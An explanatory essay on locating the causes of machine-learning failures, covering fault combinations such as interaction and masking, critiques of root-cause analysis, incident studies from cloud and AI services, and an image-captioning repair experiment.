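# Finding the causes of unwanted machine-learning behaviour across the whole pipeline

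## The pipeline, its faults and the meaning of "root cause"

A machine-learning application, such as a spam filter or chatbot, is a computer program that gets part of its behaviour from a model. A model is a mathematical function whose settings are fitted to examples during training, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. People collect and clean the examples, train and test the model, run it on servers, give it instructions and build a product around it. The pipeline is all of this, from the raw data to the person using the product. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues estimated that a mature system might contain at most 5% machine-learning code, the rest being "glue" that moves data around.

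When an application misbehaves, the fault may have begun in the data, the training, the tests, the serving code, the instructions or the way the application is used, or in several of these at once. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources on monitoring deployed systems. The most common complaint, found in 31 of them, was that faults are hard to locate among components that depend on one another.

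### Two pipelines, stage by stage

*Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Shankar and Parameswaran, 2021) describes a simple pipeline that predicts whether a New York taxi rider will tip more than 20% of the fare. Its data is a table with one row per ride and 17 columns. A cleaning step removes or repairs broken rows, and a feature step turns the rest into numbers the model can use. Training then fits a random forest, a large collection of decision trees whose predictions are combined by vote, and evaluation measures the share of rides it predicts correctly. After launch, new rides go through the same cleaning and feature code, and the model returns a probability between 0 and 1. The true tips arrive later, sometimes much later, and the accuracy of the live predictions can't be computed until then.

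Each step can go wrong in its own way. The engineers interviewed for *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) described filters that threw away too much data and joins that matched the wrong rows. The feature code may behave differently in training and in live use. Conditions can also change after training. For example, riders tip less in a recession, so a model trained in better years overestimates tips.

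A chatbot's pipeline has more stages, and they are more expensive. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. The resulting model can continue almost any document but is not yet a good assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trains it further on example conversations that show good answers. Reinforcement learning then has the model produce answers, scores each one with a reward signal, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a second model trained on people's preferences, or from an automatic check such as running the code the chatbot wrote. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are together called post-training.

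The next stage is evaluation, and evaluation software also has bugs. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) classified reported problems in this software by cause and by step. Of the problems caused by algorithmic errors, 43.3% were in the code that scores individual answers. A bug in that code can cause a bad model to pass or a good one to fail.

Serving is the software that spreads requests over many machines and picks each next word using the model's probabilities. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company puts before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. The company also adds product features such as memory, web search and the ability to run programs, along with feedback buttons whose clicks may be used in further training. An engineer can retrain the taxi model in a lunch break, but almost nobody can repeat a chatbot's pretraining to check a hunch. This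 difference affects how causes can be tested.

### A clinic that phones its patients

This section uses an invented example to define its terms. A clinic has 1,000 appointments a week. A classifier scores each patient's risk of missing their appointment, and a receptionist phones everyone whose score is above a cut-off. Normally, 50 patients a week miss their appointment. One month, this rises to 80 a week.

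The rise is the *failure*, meaning behaviour of the whole application that its makers or users did not want. The definition is loose because a learned model has hardly any specification to depart from. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define failure as a departure from correct service, and they allow that the written specification may itself be wrong. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses the formula D, S ⊨ R, meaning that a system behaving as S meets the requirements R, given assumptions D about the world. Nobody wrote out S for the clinic's classifier, because S came from data, and its makers left much of D unstated. The first sign of a problem is that R is not met, which in this case means empty chairs.

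Suppose the clinic investigates and finds that a bug in the booking form loses some patients' addresses. It also finds that the feature code, which works out how far each patient lives from the clinic, writes a zero when there is no address. The model has learned that people who live next door turn up, so it gives patients with missing addresses low scores, and nobody phones them.

Each of the two defects is a *fault*. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish a fault from an *error*, which is a wrong state inside the system, here the false zero in the distance column. An error may or may not cause a failure that anyone outside notices. In their terms, a fault is dormant while it produces no error. The zero-writing code had been dormant for years because every patient had an address. One component's failure can be another's fault, which Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*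 draws as a repeating sequence. In this case, the form's failure to deliver an address is a faulty input to the classifier.

A *contributing factor* is any condition without which the failure would have been absent, rarer or milder. Both faults are contributing factors. The clinic's lack of text reminders is another, even though it is a choice and not a defect, because reminders would have caught some of the forgotten patients. A *root cause* is a contributing factor, or a set of them, far enough back that changing it keeps the failure from recurring. Whether anything should be called a root cause is disputed.

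### Four ways for two faults to combine

The form and the feature code did harm only together, so this was an *interaction*. Two faults can also form a *chain*, where one causes the other, or an *overlap*, where separate faults each do some harm but look like a single problem. In *masking*, one fault hides or offsets the other. The table gives an invented pair of faults for each pattern, with the number of missed appointments per 1,000.

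| Pattern | Fault A | Fault B | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Training data omits bookings made by phone | Retrained model scores those patients too low | 50 | 50, until the next retraining | 80 | 80 |
| Interaction | Form loses addresses | Feature code turns blanks into zeros | 50 | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Overlap | Call list leaves out evening appointments | Model misjudges new morning patients | 50 | 70 | 65 | 85 |
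| Masking | Distances come in miles where the model expects kilometres, so scores are too low | Cut-off is too low, so with correct scores the list is too long to finish | 50 | 75 | 70 | 52 |

An investigator starts with only the last column and must use *ablation* to learn the others: remove or replace one element, run the system again and see what changes. But a single ablation can mislead. In the interaction, repairing either the feature code or the form lowers the count to 50, so a team that tries only one repair blames whichever element it repaired. In the chain, putting last month's model back works only until the next retraining. In the overlap, repairing the call list completely fixes that fault, but the count falls only from 85 to 65 because a different fault remains, and the team may wrongly conclude that the repair was done badly.

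Masking is the worst of these. With 1,000 appointments and a 5% chance of missing each, chance alone moves the weekly count by about seven either way around 50, so 52 missed appointments looks normal and nobody would look for a fault. If someone does correct the units, missed appointments jump from 52 to 70, and a sensible manager will undo the correction.

### Why learned systems invite combinations

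Sculley and colleagues at Google gave the classic statement of the problem, which they called CACE, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Training sets a model's weights on features x₁ to xₙ jointly, so if the distribution of x₁ shifts and the model is retrained or adapts, the weights on the other n − 1 features may all change. Adding or removing a feature can have the same effect, as can changing the learning settings, the sampling method or the choice of data. A fault in one feature can therefore make the model treat another oddly.

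This is less of a problem in ordinary software because its parts have specifications. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, compare a learned system with a program that computes taxes. If the deductions are wrong because the income figure was wrong, the deductions module is not at fault, since it handled its input correctly. Engineers can check the modules one at a time to find the faulty one, and a correct repair never makes the whole program less correct. A learned component has no such standard for each input. People expect it to be wrong some of the time, so one wrong output doesn't establish that the component is at fault.

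Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that real specifications are often informal or missing and that conventional programs also interact in unforeseen ways, so machine-learning systems differ from them in degree. Merging the parts into one large model does not solve the problem either. One practitioner interviewed for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) found end-to-end models far harder to debug than modular pipelines, where perception, planning and control connect through clear interfaces.

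Components also adapt to each other's errors. Sculley and colleagues describe a model that fits itself to a miscalibrated input signal, then gets worse when another team quietly corrects the signal. The same can happen when engineers stack small correcting models on top of an old one. The result may be what Sculley and colleagues call an improvement deadlock, where making any single component more accurate harms the system. Researchers have since measured masking between components in several systems, including one for image captioning.

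Retraining everything downstream is not always enough. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) built a detection system of the sort a self-driving car might use. One model estimates disparity, the shift of each point between the pictures from two side-by-side cameras, which is used to calculate distance. Other models then look for cars and pedestrians in the resulting three-dimensional scene. The researchers swapped in a better disparity model, with an average error of 1.21 instead of 1.28, and retrained the detectors. Car detection got worse. Average precision, where higher is better, fell from 39.91 to 38.75 with one type of detector, and it also fell with a second type. This was probably because the new disparity model was more accurate close up but less accurate far away, where most cars are.

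Their pedestrian result is more interesting, because it amounts to a measured interaction. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparity model was the better one, and yet the score of one detector dropped from 34.42 to 27.64. That detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes had probably become noisier. When the researchers trained it on nearby pedestrians only, the new disparity model came out ahead, 34.20 against 30.53. So the harm needed both the new model and the distant training examples. (The second detector hardly moved in the original test, 43.02 to 43.10, so none of this is a law.)

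Wu and colleagues explain such results by splitting the final model's excess loss into three terms:

excess loss = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

Upstream error arises when the earlier model does not supply the information the task needs. Approximation error arises when the final model is too simple to use the information it gets, and estimation error when it has too few examples to learn how to use it. An earlier model can improve on its own metric and still increase any of these three errors. In a constructed case of pure masking, two models err in opposite ways and a third has learned to combine their outputs into perfect answers. Correcting one of the first two removes information the third needs, and retraining the third does not restore it.

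Finally, these faults tend to produce no obvious error. A conventional program with a serious defect often crashes or returns something absurd, but the clinic's classifier returns an ordinary number when it is fed a false zero. Because true outcomes come late, teams monitor substitutes, such as whether each feature still has the distribution it had in training. Shankar and Parameswaran point out that such tests raise many false alarms when there are thousands of features, and that on large datasets they flag differences too small to matter. Monitoring is also incomplete. Naveed and colleagues divide a deployed system into five layers (data preparation, the model's own outputs, agent behaviour, servers, and the surrounding application), and none of their 94 sources monitors all five. The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more likely it is to coincide with another.

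### Would it have happened anyway?

The usual test for a cause is counterfactual: would the failure have happened without it? Ablation applies this test by removing a suspected cause and checking whether the failure goes away. It works well on the clinic's original problem. Removing the form's bug returns the count to 50, and so does removing the zero-writing, so the test correctly identifies both as contributing factors.

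Suppose the call list leaves out evening appointments and the model also scores every evening patient as safe. Either fault alone means that nobody phones these patients, and missed appointments rise to 70. Both faults together also give 70, because they affect the same patients. Repairing only one fault leaves the count at 70, so neither passes the test, which taken literally implies that the twenty extra missed appointments have no cause. The test also fails when one fault masks another, because removing the masking fault makes the results worse and so makes that fault look like a benefit.

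The obvious remedy is to test sets of faults. Repairing the call list and the model together reduces the count to 50. Computer scientists have formalized this idea in definitions of a joint cause. But testing sets can require many trials. Twenty suspected faults give 20 single tests and 190 pairs, but 1,048,575 possible combinations in all, and every trial means rerunning at least part of the pipeline. Most investigators can't run even one trial that reaches back into a chatbot's pretraining.

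The test also counts too many things as causes. The failure would not have happened without electricity or without the clinic, so both would count. When the test works, it can show whether something contributed, but it can't rank the contributors, and calling one of them the "root cause" means ranking them in some way.

### Whether root causes exist

Richard Cook, a physician at the University of Chicago, makes a well-known objection to the term in *How Complex Systems Fail*. Hazardous systems such as hospitals and power plants have many layers of defences, which normally stop a single small fault. These systems always contain many such faults, and an accident happens when several combine, each necessary but sufficient only together. Cook therefore calls naming one as the root cause "fundamentally wrong" and says it serves a social need to find something to blame. The essay *each necessary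 but only jointly sufficient* (2012), on the engineering blog Kitchen Soap, applies the argument to software outages, and Dekker and Pitzer (2015) count the belief that investigators can find root causes among the myths of the safety profession.

The practice has critics in medicine. Card (2016), in *The problem with '5 whys'*, criticises the popular technique of asking "why?" five times and treating the last answer as the root cause. In Card's example, a patient got someone else's medicine. Answered honestly, the whys can lead from an unchecked wristband to a broken label printer and end at poor product design. They can also lead through the printer to the hospital's habit of treating such equipment as unimportant for safety, or through a nursing shortage and a norovirus outbreak to a culture of just getting the job done. A fuller diagram of the incident has more than 75 causes and contributing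 factors, of which five whys would pick one. Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017), in *The problem with root cause analysis*, think the name itself is harmful because it suggests a single cause at the end of a straight line.

*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* finds that investigators often look for a single cause, a pitfall known as "root cause seduction". Defenders of root cause analysis can answer that nobody competent believes in a single cause. *Root causes and fields of action to address unplanned hospitalisation*, a study that uses the method, assumes that several causes add up before a critical event. The defenders may be right about the method as textbooks describe it, but not about how investigators often use it.

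But Cook's argument has a gap. If every contributor was necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented that accident, so the investigator has many places to intervene rather than none. The premise also describes only one of the four patterns, interaction, and does not fit an overlap in which either fault was enough. It also assumes that the pipeline has defences. If nothing checks for blank addresses, a single bad fault can do harm alone. Cook's better point is that the mix of hidden faults keeps changing, so the identical accident was unlikely to happen again anyway, and a repair aimed at it may add little besides complexity.

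The answer that survives these objections is to define a root cause relative to a repair that someone can make, which means there need not be a single one. Hospital investigators already use the term this way. *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system and root cause analysis* defines a root cause as the element that, if corrected, would prevent similar incidents. On this view, the company that sells the clinic its booking form should treat the lost addresses as the root cause, and the clinic's own engineer should treat the code that writes zeros as the root cause, without contradiction. The engineer's repair is arguably better, since it also covers blanks from other sources. The best repair doesn't have to be the one furthest back in the chain of causes. Card notes that a device that makes it impossible to give medicine without checking the wristband would do more to prevent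 a repeat than a better printer, although the printer is further back in the chain.

This means that a root cause depends partly on what people are willing and able to change. Peerally and colleagues warn that investigators stop at a "cause of mutual convenience", which leaves out whatever the organisation would rather not address. In one hospital they describe, a surgeon implanted the wrong lens in a patient's eye. Investigators blamed the presence of two lenses in the operating room and a failed double check, and the hospital responded with a new protocol, training and a poster. A year later, a different surgeon there implanted the wrong lens in another patient.

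To call something a root cause in this sense is to predict that changing it will keep the failure from coming back. The hospital's verdict could therefore be tested, and its prediction turned out to be wrong. The root cause may also be in a part that the investigator does not control. A company that builds a product on another firm's chatbot can quickly rewrite its own system prompt, but if the trouble comes from post-training, someone else has to fix it.

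## How often failures have several causes: outage records and interviews

Cook's argument that accidents need several faults at once was about hospitals and power plants, and it may not apply to machine learning. Measuring how often it does would require a large sample of failures with every cause of each failure recorded. Existing studies approximate this in different ways, and their results depend heavily on their methods.

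### Outages of one Google pipeline

In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) reviewed outages of one of Google's oldest and largest machine-learning pipelines. They used well over a decade of postmortems, the accounts engineers write after an incident to explain what happened and what they repaired. They classified each outage by whether it was specific to machine learning and by whether it came from the pipeline being a distributed system, one spread over many machines that have to coordinate.

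Most of the outages were not specific to machine learning. Huyen (2022), in a set of Stanford lecture notes titled *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, puts the count at 60 out of 96, which leaves 36 (37.5%) for machine learning. McGlohon (2021), in *Demystifying ML in Production*, describes the same study but gives 30% as "inherent to ML" and 40% as "inherent to distributed systems", perhaps because "inherent" was the stricter test. The typical outage was one that any large data-processing system might have, such as a scheduler error, an incorrect join of data from several sources, or a new version released without proper checks.

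Sorting outages into kinds doesn't show how often causes combine, because an outage that needed both a scheduler bug and a missing check still counts once. McGlohon's percentages don't show this either, because we don't know how many outages belonged to both groups. If none did, 30% belonged to neither.

The two kinds of failure are also hard to separate, and giving a failure only one label can hide a link between the model and the systems around it. Huyen points out that a server can crash for ordinary reasons but do so more often because machine learning needs so much computing power. Conversely, according to Underwood (2021), in *SRE for ML*, quality problems in an established model often come from faults in the systems around it, such as a stalled pipeline or a wrong serving setting.

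The 96 outages also probably include too few faults of a kind typical of machine learning, in which the pipeline keeps running but makes slightly worse predictions. Engineers may never write a postmortem about such a fault.

### Data cascades

Interviews can reveal failures that outage records miss. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people who were building AI for high-stakes uses such as cancer detection, landslide detection and loans. Twenty-three worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the United States, and 14 in East and West African countries. The interviews lasted about 75 minutes each and ran from May to July 2020.

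The researchers were looking for data cascades, which they define as "compounding events causing negative, downstream effects from data issues". For example, a team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike, and local rangers told them the predictions were wrong. Most of the poaching attacks turned out to be missing from the data. If the rangers had followed the model, they might have concentrated on some areas and left others open to poachers.

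Of the 53 practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% (24 people) reported two or more in a given project. The most common type, reported by 54.7%, arose when models were used in the physical world. For example, rain or wind moved a traffic camera, or a drop of oil on an image looked like cancer. A second type, reported by 43.4%, arose when practitioners made decisions about data, such as which records to discard, without enough expertise in the subject. Conflicting incentives caused cascades for 32.1%, and poor documentation between organisations did for 20.8%. The cascades involving the physical world took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared after the system had gone live.

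A cascade is a chain by definition, but some of the examples are also interactions. Developers used spotless images to train models for detecting eye disease, and the models failed in use when the images had small specks of dust on them. The specks would probably have done less harm to a model trained on images with specks, which is why a few of the practitioners deliberately added noise to their training data. Spotless training images would also have been fine if the clinics' images had been spotless.

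The 92% is the share of interviewees who had seen at least one cascade, not the share of failures that were cascades. An engineer who had seen one cascade and thirty simple bugs counts the same as one who had seen only cascades. The interviewers also asked specifically about the upstream and downstream effects of data, which made people more likely to describe chains. They found interviewees partly through personal contacts and referrals, and chose fields where good data is scarce. After a project fails, it is also easy to arrange its troubles into a story in which each one led to the next, and nobody reran anything to check.

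The 45.3% figure seems closer to a measure of how often failures have several causes, since it concerns several problems in the same project, but two cascades in one project may have been unrelated. The biases also don't all run in the same direction. Some lower the count, because a cascade that takes three years to surface won't come up in an interview held after two.

### Incident records from generative AI services

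Two more recent studies sort serious incidents by cause in Microsoft services that run large language models for customers. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) draws on records from June 2020 to February 2024. Its analysis of causes covers only high-severity incidents with a detailed explanation, and company policy prevented the researchers from publishing how many there were. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers all 156 high-severity incidents on one platform from April to June 2025.

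| Chen and colleagues | Share | Ranganathan and colleagues | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | Inference engine | 60% |
| Configuration | 24.5% | Infrastructure | 20% |
| Code bugs | 21.5% | Model configuration | 16% |
| Customers' incorrect use | 14.1% | Operations | 4% |
| Operators' errors | 12.7% | | |

The inference engine is the software that loads the model and computes its answers. Most of its failures were timeouts or a lack of resources such as memory. Chen and colleagues have no such category, and would presumably have filed a timeout under whatever caused it. The two columns therefore differ partly because the researchers traced failures back to different stages, and the difference doesn't show that infrastructure became more reliable after 2024.

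Both columns add up to 100% because both studies assigned each incident one cause. When an incident fitted several categories, Chen and colleagues chose the most prominent, while Ranganathan and colleagues chose the one that appeared first in the incident summary. Both rules are sensible for making a chart, but they remove every combination of causes from the data.

Examples in the two studies suggest that some failures had a combination of causes. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which someone deploys an invalid model and a defect in the code discards the resulting error, so the invalid model stays in place and answers customers. This failure requires both the invalid model and the code defect, but it is filed as a code bug. Ranganathan and colleagues describe a case in which bursts of traffic overloaded the servers while some customers were also sending requests with unusually demanding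 settings. In response, the engineers capped the number of waiting requests, changed how the servers grouped them, adjusted the number of copies of the model and limited the settings customers could choose. It's hard to single out one cause that these changes addressed.

Both teams checked whether different people would assign the same label, and agreement was very high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 for causes in one study and 0.89 in the other, where 1 is perfect agreement). But two people could agree perfectly by both choosing the first cause in a summary that lists five, so high agreement doesn't show that each failure had only one cause.

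Inferring the causes from the repairs doesn't work well either. In Chen and colleagues' data, code bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% of them by changing code, since it is usually faster to go back to an earlier version or add more machines.

Public records contain even less about causes. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) analysed eight services from three providers in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*. Their dataset, *LLM Service Outages and Incident Reports* (2024), comes from the status pages where OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI report their own outages. Such records are good for measuring how often a service fails and how quickly it recovers, but they include only what the company chooses to publish about the reasons.

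Complaints from users are independent of the companies, but they don't show how many causes an outage had, because users can't see inside the service. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports an analysis by the firm Ookla of 3.7 million problems that Americans reported on the website Downdetector. Ookla counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its median number of reports. Across four major AI apps, these days rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and 39 of the 51 involved Anthropic's Claude. Growth in the number of users could explain part of the increase.

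### What happens when investigators count every factor

The best evidence on combinations of causes comes from a study of cloud computing in general. In *AutoARTS*, Dogga, Bansal and colleagues (2023) examined 2,051 serious incidents in 468 Microsoft Azure services and recorded all the contributing factors they could find. They read the reports and the engineers' discussions, and asked the engineers when something was unclear. The work took more than four person-years and produced 346 categories of cause.

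Over 75% of the incidents had more than one contributing factor. About half had four or more, and the average was 3.6. In one incident, a service became unavailable after a single customer sent it 60 times as much traffic as it could handle. The incident was originally labelled "Service – Load Threshold", but Dogga and colleagues also found that neither side had limited the traffic, that the code handling the failed requests did not release the resources they had taken, and that no monitor caught the early symptoms. The team also couldn't see its own measurements during the outage, because it kept them on the service that had failed.

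They argue that limiting the traffic, repairing the leak and adding a monitor that restarted the service would each have prevented the outage. This fits Cook's account of accidents.

How much we can conclude from the 75% figure depends on what should count as a cause. The most common factor, present in 61% of incidents, was a gap in detection, such as a missing alert or test. The most common pair, present in 15%, was a bug in a code change and a missing alert, but one could object that this is really a single fault that people were slow to notice. Every bug that reaches customers has also got past the tests, so an investigator could list "insufficient testing" as a factor in nearly every incident and bring the share with several factors close to 100%.

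The published figures allow a rough correction that excludes detection gaps. Even if all of the 61% of incidents with a detection gap had several factors, at least 75 − 61 = 14% of incidents had several factors, none of them a detection gap. The share with two or more factors other than detection gaps is therefore between 14% and roughly 75%. That range is wide, and excluding every detection gap is too strict, because an alert that lets someone restart a service in time does prevent the failure.

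The nearest equivalent for a language-model application is much smaller. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wei Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner. In one, a logging bug saved an error page where the assistant kept its data. A language model read the page and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face hosts AI models), which the assistant delivered in a routine digest. The logging bug and the model's tendency to write an analysis of whatever it was given together caused the false report.

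Each of Wu's postmortems has to name a trigger that started the incident, an amplifier that spread it and a concealer that kept people from noticing, and explain which conditions came together for the first time. Nearly every incident had all three layers, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because having to name all three encourages people to find them. Wu also included only failures that had gone unnoticed for a while, which lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, so something was bound to be concealing them. Nobody independent took part in classifying the incidents. Wu, who owns the system, did it with help from Claude, which had also helped to build it.

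Still, I would not conclude that the form invented the combinations.

The error page and the fabricated crisis are both on record, regardless of what the form's fields are called, but a form with a single "cause" field would have left one of them out.

### Whether any share can be called joint

No study measures what share of machine-learning failures are joint, meaning that two or more faults together caused a failure that none would have caused alone. Measuring this would require rerunning a random sample of failures with the suspected faults removed, first one at a time and then in groups. The studies above rely on reports and memories, which rarely show whether a second fault was necessary, made the failure worse, or was merely present. For the same reason, they can't give separate frequencies for chains, interactions, overlaps and masking. Masking is probably the most undercounted, since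 it may not lead to an incident report.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of incidents in AI safety as "nascent" and notes that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk.

Failures often have several causes in the weaker sense that more than one condition contributed to them. This is true of about three-quarters of the serious Azure incidents. Machine-learning applications run on similar infrastructure and add faults of their own, so there is little reason to expect a much lower figure for them, but this is an inference from cloud computing and the true figure could be quite different.

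## An image-captioning system repaired one component at a time

Researchers have rerun failures in this way for at least one small system, removing the suspected faults one at a time and then together. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) paid people to correct the output of each component of a program that writes captions for photographs, and measured how much the captions improved.

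The program dates from 2015 and has three components that work in sequence. A detector takes the photograph and lists words that might belong in the caption, each with a confidence score, drawn from the 1,000 most common words in its training captions. A language model, much simpler than those behind chatbots, turns the list into 500 likely sentences without access to the photograph. A reranker then compares the sentences with the photograph and picks the best match. The builders trained each component separately on a public collection of 160,000 images, each with five human-written captions.

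Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, corrected the components' outputs for 1,000 images, rather than the components themselves, and the rest of the system ran again on the corrected outputs. For the detector, they removed wrong or unimportant objects and activities from the list and added missing ones. For the language model, they removed sentences that were not fluent or that described something unlikely, such as a cat playing a video game. They did this without seeing the photograph, since the language model doesn't see it either. For the reranker, they chose the best of its ten top-ranked captions. Workers also rated the final captions from 1 to 5, and a caption counted as satisfactory if most of them gave it a 4 or 5. The repairs and ratings cost $1,850 in total.

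### The blender and the teddy bear

For one image, the system wrote "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although there was no blender. The detector had listed "blender", but with a low score of 0.57. The language model had built an implausible sentence around the word. Kästner and colleagues note that this sentence was only 108th in the model's list of 500. The reranker chose it despite the detector's low score for "blender".

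Nushi and colleagues call this *component entanglement*, meaning that the components depend on one another so closely that nobody can tell from their outputs how much each contributed to a mistake. This case looks like an interaction, in the sense used for the clinic, because a stricter version of any one component would probably have kept the blender out of the caption. The caption might still have been poor, because according to Kästner and colleagues, none of the top-ranked alternatives was particularly good.

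Another image shows a teddy bear wearing glasses, with a keyboard. The detector wrongly listed "computer", and the system wrote "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". The repair deleted "computer" and raised the scores of the correct words to 1.0. The new caption was worse because it described "a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear", and the image contains no person. The language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses, so it added a person wearing them.

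This is *non-monotonic error*, meaning that a better component can make the whole system worse. It is also a case of masking, because the detector's low score for "glasses", only 0.63, had kept the language model's weakness from showing in the caption. But the repair changed two things at once, so it's not certain which one added the person to the caption. Kästner and colleagues suspect the higher score for "glasses", but checking this would require deleting "computer" and leaving the other scores unchanged.

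Repairs sometimes lowered the average results too. Correcting only the detector's objects raised the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 69.1%, but correcting the activities as well lowered it to 68.0%. Correcting only the activities gave 57.1%, slightly worse than no repair. These drops are small enough to be chance, but Nushi and colleagues found a mechanism for them. The language model often put correct verbs into captions that made no sense, such as "A woman holding an office".

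### Why good components don't guarantee a good system

Kästner and colleagues use both captions to explain why learned components don't compose. A learned component has no specification, only an average score on test examples. Combining components that score well doesn't ensure a good system in the way that combining correct modules ensures a correct program.

If three components are each right 90% of the time and any mistake ruins the result, the whole system could be right between 70% of the time, if the mistakes never coincide, and 90%, if they always do. It could do even better if later components can compensate for earlier mistakes. Each component's score is also measured on its own test inputs, which may differ from the previous component's output.

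Kästner and colleagues suggest that the reranker may have learned to compensate for other components' mistakes. For example, it might give lower scores to sentences that mention people because the language model often adds people who aren't in the image. In ordinary software, engineers sometimes write rules for conflicts between components, such as taking the lowest speed when several parts of a self-driving car propose different ones. But a learned rule isn't written down, so an engineer who improves the detector can't look up which of its mistakes the reranker was relying on.

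### What each repair was worth

The table gives the results for the 1,000 images. The last two columns show numbers of captions, converted from percentages in *Quality Control and Optimization for Hybrid Crowd-Machine Learning Systems* (Nushi, 2016). Before any repair, 578 captions were good and 422 were bad.

| Repaired | Satisfactory captions | Good captions spoiled | Bad captions rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
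| Nothing | 57.8% | | |
| Detector | 68.0% | 97 | 199 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 24 | 39 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 32 | 190 |
| All three | 86.9% | 24 | 315 |

The single repairs gain 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, a total of 27.5, and all three together gain 29.1. The gains are therefore almost additive on average, and the remaining 1.6 points could come from an interaction between the repairs. The difference may also be due to chance, because each percentage has a standard error of 1 to 1.6 points in a sample of 1,000 images.

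Even its sign depends on the scale. In relative terms, the single repairs multiply the number of good captions by 1.176, 1.026 and 1.273, which predicts

57.8% × 1.176 × 1.026 × 1.273 ≈ 88.8%

for all three. The actual figure, 86.9%, is lower, as if the repairs got in each other's way. But one can also count failures. The single repairs reduce the number of bad captions by 24%, 4% and 37%. If each removed the same fraction of whatever failures the others left, then

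42.2% × 0.758 × 0.964 × 0.626 ≈ 19.3%

of the captions would still be bad. Only 13.1% were, as if the repairs helped each other considerably.

The near-additivity also hides two large effects that nearly cancel out. Applied singly, the repairs spoiled 97 + 24 + 32 = 153 good captions and rescued 199 + 39 + 190 = 428 bad ones. Applied together, they spoiled only 24 and rescued only 315, which is 129 fewer spoiled and 113 fewer rescued. The difference between 129 and 113 is 16 captions, or the 1.6 points.

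The first effect is mostly masking. For at least about 70 images, repairing only the detector ruined a good caption, and repairing the other components as well made it good again. The second effect probably arises because more than one repair could fix the same caption, so adding up the single repairs counts it more than once. This is how an interaction appears when components are repaired separately, as in the clinic example, where fixing either the booking form or the feature code would have worked. Some of the changes will be noise, since workers rated the captions again after each repair. But noise can't explain most of the 97 captions spoiled by repairing the detector, because repairing the language model spoiled only 24 in total.

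### The surprise about the reranker

The designers had expected the detector to be the best component to improve, but in the experiment it was the reranker. Repairing the detector rescued slightly more captions (199, against 190 for the reranker), but repairing the reranker spoiled only a third as many good ones.

The reranker also had an advantage because it is the last component, so no later component can undo a correction to it. And a person who picks the best of ten captions will avoid the ones that mention blenders, which corrects the detector's mistake as well as the reranker's. A large gain from repairing the reranker therefore shows that it's a good place to intervene, but not that it caused most of the failures. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) states the general rule that reducing error by intervening at one stage does not show that the stage is the only root cause.

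Even a perfect reranker couldn't have fixed the captions for 19.2% of the images, because most workers found no suitable caption among the ten. An earlier component had to change first. For 13.1% of the images, no combination of repairs that the team tried was enough. Some of these photographs showed things outside the detector's vocabulary, such as a guitar. In another case, "horse" was in the word list both before and after the repair, but the language model gave the scene such a low probability that none of its sentences described it. Other images failed because people describe them in many different ways and the raters disagreed. Faults like the missing guitar come from the system's design, so correcting a component within that design can't remove them.

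### The missing pairs

Three components can be repaired in eight combinations, counting the one with no repairs. Nushi and colleagues published results for five of these and left out the three in which two components are repaired. Their recommendation to improve the detector only together with the language model is plausible, but they give no figure for the gain from repairing both. All eight results are also needed to calculate Shapley values, which divide a joint gain among its contributors.

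Later experiments have shown what single repairs can miss. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, built a system that finds a question in a table of 200 entries and then answers it, using one language model for each step. With GPT-4o mini in both steps, replacing the model in either step alone gained nothing. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet finding the question and Gemini 1.5 Pro answering it, the system got everything right. An investigator who tried only single replacements would have concluded that neither step was the problem. (The researchers made up this task, and they also found that a better component often does make a better system.)

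*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of the components that can be added to a language-model agent. On a set of school mathematics problems, a search that added one component at a time stopped after the first, with 22% of the answers correct, while the best combination had three components and reached 43%. In a document-retrieval system, *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found that the gain from the final combination was only 28% of the sum of the single gains, although the components in that combination didn't exactly match those tested singly. We therefore can't assume that gains in other systems will be nearly additive, as they were in the captioning system.

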